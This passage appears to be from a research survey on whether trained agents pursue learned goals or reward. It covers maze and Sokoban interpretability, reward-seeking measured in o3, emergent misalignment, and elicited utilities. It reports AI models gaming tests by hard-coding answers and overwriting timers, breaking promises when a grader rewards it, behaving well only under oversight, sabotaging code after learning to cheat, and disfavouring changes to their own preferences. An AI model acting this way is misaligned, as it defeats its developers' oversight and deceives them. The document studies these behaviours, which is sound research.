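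Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training an agent on the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so training would concentrate on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. When 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner, agents trained this way learned to find it, while agents trained the usual way didn't.

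The method needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In the keys-and-chests task, one version had to estimate this from the agent's own attempts, which rarely went well in the unusual levels, and that version did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the unusual levels, which is a substantial assumption because designers may not have thought about those cases.

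### Inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

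Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the route to the cheese separated from the route to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The distances clearly matter, but the model still got more than one maze in six wrong. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the situation influences which one prevails.

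A single objective could produce some of this behaviour. Suppose the corner is worth 2 and the cheese 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. If the corner is 20 steps away, its present value is 2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.24. Cheese 10 steps away has a present value of 0.35, so the agent should go to the cheese. Cheese 25 steps away has a present value of 0.07, so the agent should go to the corner.

But discounting depends on the number of steps, and the researchers found that straight-line distance also mattered, even after controlling for steps. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the network more than cheese that was the same number of steps away but farther in a straight line. A utility function could include straight-line distance, but it seems more natural to explain the behavior as a response to seeing cheese nearby.

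Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. They examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

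They could also steer the network by changing one number out of 32,768. Setting it to a high value often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

The researchers changed a representation of a goal's location and the agent went somewhere else, which is much better evidence about mechanism than the network's behaviour alone. It doesn't show that the network assigns values to the cheese and the corner and compares them, and some other results fit that explanation poorly. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding more of it had no effect. For the corner, only adding the associated activity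 had an effect. If each goal had a single adjustable strength, adding and subtracting should usually both have worked.

### A network that learned to plan

The maze network could be following learned responses without planning a route. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

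The designers didn't give the agent a model of the game or a planning procedure. Its network has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for evidence that this agent does all three.

For the first, they trained simple classifiers to read two predictions from the network's activity at each square: the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The classifiers did far better with the network's activity than with the board itself, so they were probably reading the network's predictions rather than computing the answers themselves. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from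 boxes to targets.

Over the rounds of computation, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds, its plans matched its later moves more closely. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them, because it comes mostly from examples like the blocked route.

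To test whether the plans influenced actions, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited the network's activity to remove the short route from its plan and add the first step of the long one. They edited each of the network's three layers in turn:

| What the researchers edited | Agent solved the puzzle by the long route | The same with random edits |
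| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a limit on planning in a similar Sokoban network. The network couldn't solve a 40-by-40 level because its plan faded before it extended beyond 10–15 squares.

Bush and colleagues found that training without an explicit model of the environment can produce a network that predicts consequences and plans with those predictions, which supports Turner's critics on one important point. But the plans they found concern the movements of boxes and the agent, and they didn't look for a representation of reward. In ordinary Sokoban, an agent that plans to get boxes onto targets behaves just like one that plans to get reward, so a network that plans internally doesn't have to be a reward optimiser.

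### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train large systems in many stages, so it matters whether a new stage replaces the goal from an earlier one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents. Each agent first learned to find one type of object, such as a red cross. In a second stage, most trained on another type, such as a black ring. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other step.

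Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 mazes for each. A single score for each object described an agent's choices fairly well, even though training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects. The researchers fitted the scores to some of the pairs, using the exponential rule from inverse reinforcement learning. For 89.7% of the other pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

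This result supports the behaviour claim for these agents, at least approximately. It is compatible with Mini and colleagues' finding that distance affected which goal their network pursued. Brown and Young counted choices over many random mazes, so the effects of distance would mostly average out. An agent could therefore have consistent average preferences even if no fixed score for each object explained its choice in a particular maze.

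The scores also reflected earlier training. After the second stage, agents continued to value features of the first object, even if the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young's model explains this by giving each shape and colour a value and adding them up. In a simplified version, training raises the values of an object's shape and colour equally until they total 4. Suppose the first object is a red cross and the second is a red ring:

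| | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on the red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

After the second stage, this simplified agent still prefers the red cross, although only the red ring has earned any reward recently. The full model lets some features have more influence than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, but it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages fairly well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order made only a small difference overall.

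Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, but Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. So even in simple mazes, it is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once, so their model may not work for other systems.

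### From mazes to large models

Experiments with small agents can show what is possible. CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reasonably uses it to argue that specifying a goal perfectly wouldn't be enough to make an advanced AI safe. Using the experiment to estimate how often large systems will learn the wrong goal would be much less reasonable, because the researchers deliberately put the coin at the end of the level during training.

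The CoinRun agent also differs from a large language model in what it knows before reinforcement learning begins. The agent learned everything from the game, while a language model first learns from a vast amount of text, so it may already distinguish coins from walls and have some idea of what its trainers want. This knowledge could help it learn the intended goal, but it could also help it learn to seek reward, since the model may already represent grading and reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original essay had missed this possibility. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the coin example but tests language models.

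Large models also train on many more kinds of task. The goal "go right" works in CoinRun but doesn't help with writing a program or answering a question. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because more situations would reinforce it. If so, large models could be closer to having one objective than the maze network was. But Brown and Young's agents kept some of their earlier goals after only two stages, so more stages might leave a larger collection of goals. Experiments on one game can't show which effect would be stronger.

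Goals are also harder to find inside large models. In the maze and Sokoban networks, each part of the board has a matching place in the network, so researchers knew where to look for the cheese or a planned route. A language model that writes software has no such match between parts of its task and places in the network. Researchers can still test for a goal by editing the model's internal activity and seeing how its behavior changes, but they first have to guess what the goal is and find where the model represents it.

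## Training experiments with language models

A language model learning to write programs often gets its reward from automatic tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the only test checks that 2 and 3 give 5. A model that writes "return 5" gets the full reward. This is reward hacking, because the model scores highly in a way its designers didn't intend.

The model may have written "return 5" out of a learned habit of copying the expected answer whenever it can see a test. Or it may have reasoned that a grader would run only this test, and written whatever would pass. Only the second case is reward-seeking, which means choosing an action because the model expects it to be rewarded.

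### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Either can occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | A model sees that it could hard-code the test answers, concludes that this would score higher, and does it | A model sees that it could hard-code the answers, expects a grader to catch it, and writes a proper solution |
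| No reward-seeking | An agent steering a boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points, with no concept of reward | A model solves the task as intended without thinking about reward |

Language models can also hack without seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test to be skipped. Meinke is most concerned about a model that writes a proper solution because it expects a grader to be watching. Such a model behaves well under oversight but may stop when it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool.

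By late 2025, language models were hacking their rewards often enough that people asked Alex Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay, which argued that trained agents will not mainly value reward. Turner replied in December 2025 that "reward hacking" can mean either specification gaming, such as hard-coding test answers, or reward optimisation, in which an AI system tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible value.

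Turner argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, while the essay was about reward optimisation. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude in stages towards modifying its own reward function. Claude modified it in 8 of 33,000 trials.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value reward itself.

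One reader replied with the case of a model that was asked to speed up a function and overwrote the timer to show zero. Interfering with the measurement looks closer to reward optimisation than hard-coding an answer does. Another reader thought the timer was only an input to the reward calculation, like a camera, and that the model had not changed the calculation itself.

Another reply was that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to want to "solve the task", and invent methods that training never rewarded. Their idea of solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. If that is right, such a model could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a reward optimiser, even if it would never tamper with its reward function.

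Turner is right that hard-coding doesn't show that a model seeks reward. But a model could also be strongly motivated by its grader's approval without trying to maximize a number. Testing for this motive requires changing what the model believes its grader wants.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in several models, including o3. They define it as how much a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers causally affect its behaviour. The grader can be whatever scores the model in training, tests it afterwards or monitors it in use.

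The simplest method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In one test, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But models often recognise such prompts as tests. GPT-5.5 recognised a similar conflict as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred, so we learn little from this about what it would do if it didn't suspect a test.

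The researchers therefore used further training to change the models' beliefs. For each belief, another language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the belief was true. The model under study then learned to predict this text, much as it had with ordinary text in its original training. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how other AI models responded, so that the model under study couldn't simply imitate their responses.

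Teaching a model a single new belief isn't enough to show that it seeks reward. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After learning that EU law favoured list comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must agree and started using them.

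To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues put the grader in conflict with someone else. They trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the two copies write comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds to average over many tasks, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

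The experiments used three coding style choices that have no correct answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when one occurs. The grader's preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it.

#### The trend over o3's training

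The researchers tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and EU law, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to anyone the documents mentioned.

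Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two were swapped. The model broke its promise this often:

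| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promises at a rate close to 87% before it learned from any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, after which it kept its promise in 91% of runs, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task completed. A developer who saw only this copy might have concluded that it was honest. On a task about falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was also small in the early version and large in the late version.

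#### How good is the measure?

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so the researchers first tested the method on models whose aim they knew. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

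They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. After this training, gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model given similar training, changed much less, and Redwood had already judged that it had learned to hack less strongly. The gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to hack was also more responsive to the grader's preferences, although neither change implies the other.

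The results apply only to coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some than on others. Unlike the released version of o3, these versions had no safety training. Some of the models rarely recalled the new beliefs while working, so the gaps may understate the strength of their preferences. But some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured the grader. Later versions of o3 may also have had a clearer concept of a grader for the documents to build on, in which case the trend would reflect a change in the model's understanding as well as its preferences.

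The trend may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was one participant's project on a training course, so it is modest evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always makes language models seek reward. The results may differ because Olmo had less reinforcement learning than o3, or a less varied kind, or because it learned less about how its developers grade it.

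Even a large gap on coding style doesn't show that a model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because o3 could satisfy the grader and still write a good program. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval so that its developers won't modify it. The two would act alike while a grader had power over them, but the second would have no reason to satisfy a grader that had lost that power.

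The experiment is still much better evidence about the model's internal workings than reward hacking alone, because the researchers changed a belief and the model's behaviour changed too. Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which represents environments that are easier to exploit differently from those that are harder to exploit, a difference that grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The model was therefore using that representation, as the maze network used its representation of the cheese, though it may have had other aims.

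### Why a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A trait could be a tendency to check the tests first, flatter the user or think about the grader. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantitatively describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common.

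The simplest such pressure follows from the policy-gradient update. Suppose a model shows a trait in a fraction p of its attempts, and its average reward is a with the trait and b without it. If one score controls how likely the trait is, each attempt changes that score on average by

α p(1 − p)(a − b)

where α is the learning rate. For a trait that raises the average reward by 0.3 and appears in half of all attempts, the change is α × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075α. If the trait appears in only 1% of attempts, the change is about 0.003α, which is 25 times smaller. A useful trait that starts out rare may therefore spread so slowly that training ends before it becomes common.

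Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts during training. In 5% of them it works out what the grader wants, and in the rest it uses a habit that only works for that kind of task:

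| Kinds of task | Times training reinforces thinking about the grader | Times it reinforces each habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 950 |
| 19 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 9 or 10 |

Training reinforces thinking about the grader the same number of times however varied the tasks are, because it is the same strategy on every task. The remaining reinforcement is divided among the task-specific habits. If the model initially thought about the grader in only 0.5% of attempts, training would reinforce this strategy 5 times, and it would take 199 kinds of task to bring each habit down to the same level. If the strategy were ten times rarer, about ten times as many kinds of task would be needed.

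*Physics of RL*, an essay about a more detailed toy model, finds the same kind of relationship. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety can make it dominate by the end. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't. A commenter adds that models that think about reward may also explore more effectively and improve faster, so reward-seeking could dominate even if it scores poorly at first.

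All this assumes that what a model learns in one kind of task carries over to others. As Puria (2026) summarises this approach in *Puria's Shortform*, high reward for a behaviour improves the model's skill at it and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations. How far these effects carry over depends on how similar the tasks are. If thinking about the grader while coding doesn't make a model more likely to think about the grader while writing an essay, varied training gives such thinking much less of an advantage.

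The argument also applies to any other strategy that works on every task, including "do what the developer intends". Task variety alone therefore gives no reason to expect reward-seeking to beat that strategy, or the reverse. Reward-seeking has an advantage when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that exploits them will score higher than one that does what the developer wanted. The quality of the grading may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

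Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework on several training pipelines and models. This is good evidence that it describes how traits change, but the prediction about variety still needs its own test. The o3 trend can't serve as that test because the late versions had more training than the early ones, as well as more varied training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same amount, some on few kinds of task and others on many, and then compare their grader gaps.

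### From cheating to other misconduct

Rewarding one bad habit can also produce others that nobody rewarded. In a study reported in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in environments that Anthropic used to train its real products. The model learned to cheat. It also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

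OpenAI describes a growing body of research with similar results. Models trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code or cheating in realistic scenarios, can start to behave badly in unrelated settings. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Højmark and colleagues think such models come to treat the grader's approval as a different target from doing the task properly. This would explain why cheating spreads to other graded tasks, but it explains sabotage less well, because sabotage would usually bring a model no approval. Another possible explanation is that the model was trained on a lot of text about people who cheat, so rewarding it for cheating may make it act more like an untrustworthy person in general.

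MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but mostly didn't develop the other misconduct. This makes sense if the model was learning what sort of character to be, since someone who takes a permitted shortcut isn't being dishonest. Højmark and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to bringing what developers reward closer to what they say they want. They describe inoculation as only a partial remedy, because models trained this way can still generalise badly.

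In both versions of the experiment, training rewarded the model for passing the same tests, and the model learned to cheat. The main difference was how the prompt described the cheating. The reward function alone gave no reason to expect one model to sabotage code more than the other.

Good behaviour can also spread. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, including some in health and education. The researchers then tested the models on more than 50 independent benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The trained models did better on over 80% of the benchmarks than models given the same amount of other training.

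### What does training select for?

A model that hacks coding tests could be seeking reward, pursuing a narrower goal such as making the tests pass, or following a bundle of habits. In ordinary training, all three could lead it to write "return 5". They predict different behaviour when something changes:

| What changes | Reward-seeking | Goal of passing the tests | Bundle of habits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
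| The model learns that the grader now ignores the tests and scores readability | It writes readable code | It still makes the tests pass | It still uses its old tricks |
| The tests run on unfamiliar software | It works out how the new grader can be satisfied | It looks for new ways to pass | The old tricks fail or don't appear |
| A button gives full reward without any code | It presses the button | It has no reason to press it | It probably ignores the button, unless it resembles something from training |

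The o3 experiment is closest to the first row, and its results are hard to explain by fixed habits alone. A habit of skipping difficult tests would not make a model switch to double quotation marks after learning that a grader favors them. A narrow goal of passing tests doesn't explain the switch either, since the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect whether a program works. The late versions of o3 must have been responding to the grader at least some of the time.

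However, they may not have been doing so all the time. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in some situations and to some degree. They suggest that the same model might think about graders when it works as an agent but, in an ordinary chat, rely on simple rules about what satisfies users. The original gpt-oss-120b's gap of 33 points is also consistent with much of its behavior coming from habits. Reward-seeking would then be one part of a mixture of goals and habits, like the one the maze network seemed to have.

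A reward-seeking model may also have no single thing to seek. Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, says models often reason about a literal grader and search for it, but there isn't one grader behind every environment. "Please whoever is grading" is a single objective in one sense, but it could mean honesty in one task and deception in the next. Redwood Research says an AI system might instead pursue something close to reward, and that several such motivations are about as plausible as reward-seeking but carry different risks.

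The remedy depends on which of these a developer is dealing with. Developers can treat a narrow goal or a bad habit by adding tasks where it leads to low scores, just as moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agent. This may not work on a reward-seeking model. A model that correctly predicts what the new tasks reward will score as well as one that does the right thing for the right reason, so training can't favour either.

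## Choice experiments with language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it would prefer, then fit a utility function to the answers. The resulting values are called elicited utilities, and researchers disagree about what they measure.

### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a method that several later studies follow. They asked a model to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and to reply only "A" or "B". Models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

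To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which goes back to work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The language model behaves as if it drew one number from each outcome's curve and chose the outcome with the higher number. The probability of choosing x over y is then

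P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z.

Suppose two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each. The variances add up to 1, so the model chooses the better outcome with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. With variances of 2 each, the probability is Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

A computer finds the means and variances that best match all the answers. To check the fit, researchers hold back some of the pairs and count how often the fitted utilities predict the option the model chose more often. Utilities unrelated to the model's choices would be right about half the time.

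GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first when it had no clear preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues count such answers as a tie, because an indifferent model still has to pick a letter. This made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. But a model that couldn't compare the two outcomes, like the person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, might also answer "A" in both orders. The method would count that as a tie too, so it can't show that a model is able to rank everything.

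### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on a set of 500 outcomes. A single utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. Choosing at random between each pair would make a quarter of these sets circular, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

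Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. Their elicited utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was nearer to the average utility of the two outcomes. In another test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest elicited utility more than 60% of the time.

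Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems that emerge with scale. Part of the trend could be due to the smallest models in the study, which had only about a billion parameters and may have had trouble with the questions.

Similar coherence has been found with a different set of outcomes. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the same method to GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios. The model's preferences were transitive in 99.78% of sampled triples, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its choices. Its preferences largely agreed with a panel of experts on principles that the experts shared, and it took consistent positions on questions that divided them, such as how an AI tutor should respond to a student's emotions.

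### Preferences that nobody intended

Elicited utilities allow researchers to calculate exchange rates between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for saving lives in two countries, and b is 2.3 for the first country and 0 for the second. Saving one person in the first country then has a utility of 2.3, about the same as saving ten people in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

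By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

These ratios alone are a poor guide to the strength of a bias. If a is 0.1 instead of 1, a difference of only 0.23 in b produces the same ten-to-one exchange rate. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore appear extremely biased when it only slightly favours one country. The bias may still be real, and later models show similar ones.

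Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had changed. Larger models were more opposed to large reversals of their preferences. This is a preference about a described future, and the researchers say it doesn't show that current models resist attempts to change them.

They then tried to change a model's preferences. They had a language model play citizens with profiles from US census data, and six of these simulated citizens voted on each question. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased.

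The test questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the result mostly shows that the training carried over to new pairings. In open questions, the model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time after training, compared with 36.6% before. Because these rates are low, it is unclear how much the training changed beyond the model's answers to forced choices.

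### Improving an outcome step by step

If someone prefers one job to another, a pay rise in the first job shouldn't make them switch to the second. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether language models meet this standard. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one feature. For example, the quality of a generator could range from poor to excellent. People and another model then checked the results, leaving 100 of these seven-step ladders.

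The models under test compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. This produced 3,000 sequences of seven choice rates per model. A sequence passes if the rate never falls as the outcome improves. For example, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 48%. The share of sequences that passed was:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
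| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that training small models to imitate larger ones may make their values more coherent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

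When GPT-5.4 directly compared two versions from the same ladder, it picked the better one about 99% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which version is better. A model can therefore prefer a good generator to a poor one, the poor one to some other outcome, and that other outcome to the good generator, which is a circle like the coffee drinker's.

Mazeika and colleagues probably found so few circles because they sampled triples at random from very different outcomes. A model's preferences are unlikely to form a circle when one of the options is an asteroid impact. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer in value, so small inconsistencies are more likely to change their order.

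The pass rate is strict in one way, because a single small dip in the choice rate fails a whole sequence. The models did respond to the improvements, since on about 95% of sequences, knowing which step a version came from helped to predict held-out choices. But the pass rate is also lenient, because a sequence passes if the choice rate never changes. A model that never chose any version of an outcome would have a choice rate of 0% at all seven steps and pass. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average choice rates varied little from the worst version to the best, so its score may partly reflect how rarely the improvements changed its answers.

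### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether elicited utilities motivate language models. A person who cares about giant pandas, for example, might work harder on an essay if a good essay would save pandas. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models, using outcomes about policies and saving people of various countries and religions or animals of various species. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

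The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes offered.

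The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it. Ties aside, the panel's verdicts were:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry judged better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Request for great effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
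| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The figure for preferred prizes is not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Requests for effort reliably helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas preferred prizes reliably helped in none.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several explanations for the lack of an effect. There was still no effect when the two prizes differed more in utility or when the models could reason before writing the essays. The models weren't already doing their best either, because asking them for effort improved on their ordinary entries, and their entries for preferred prizes were no better than those ordinary ones.

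*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online essay about the study, adds that the team first tried standard science, mathematics and coding tests. Strongly urging the models to make an effort didn't change their scores, so the team switched to writing tasks on which it did. The experiment needed tasks with room for improvement, but choosing them this way means that 76.8% isn't a typical effect of asking a model to try harder.

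One reader of the essay objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful prizes changed the quality of the work in the same set-up, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is only partly convincing, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so the mention of a bioweapon might affect a model's writing even if it didn't believe the sponsor existed. The essay prompt also told the models to focus only on the essay topic, which they may have taken as an instruction to disregard the prize.

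Another reader asked how people would behave in the same experiment, but the team hadn't run it on people. Someone may prefer that pandas survive and still write the same essay, especially if winning the prize depends on beating other contestants. Without human results, it is hard to say how large an effect a real preference should have.

Strong dislike may also affect models more than liking does. Where the difference between two policies was largest, the models seemed to do worse work for the policy they ranked low. This evidence is weak because it comes from a small part of the data, but it fits the result for harmful prizes.

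### Advice, refusals and games

Elicited preferences predict some other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked the models to compare 72 entities to which a user might donate. In separate conversations, they then gave the models other tasks involving the same entities, without telling them to act on their preferences.

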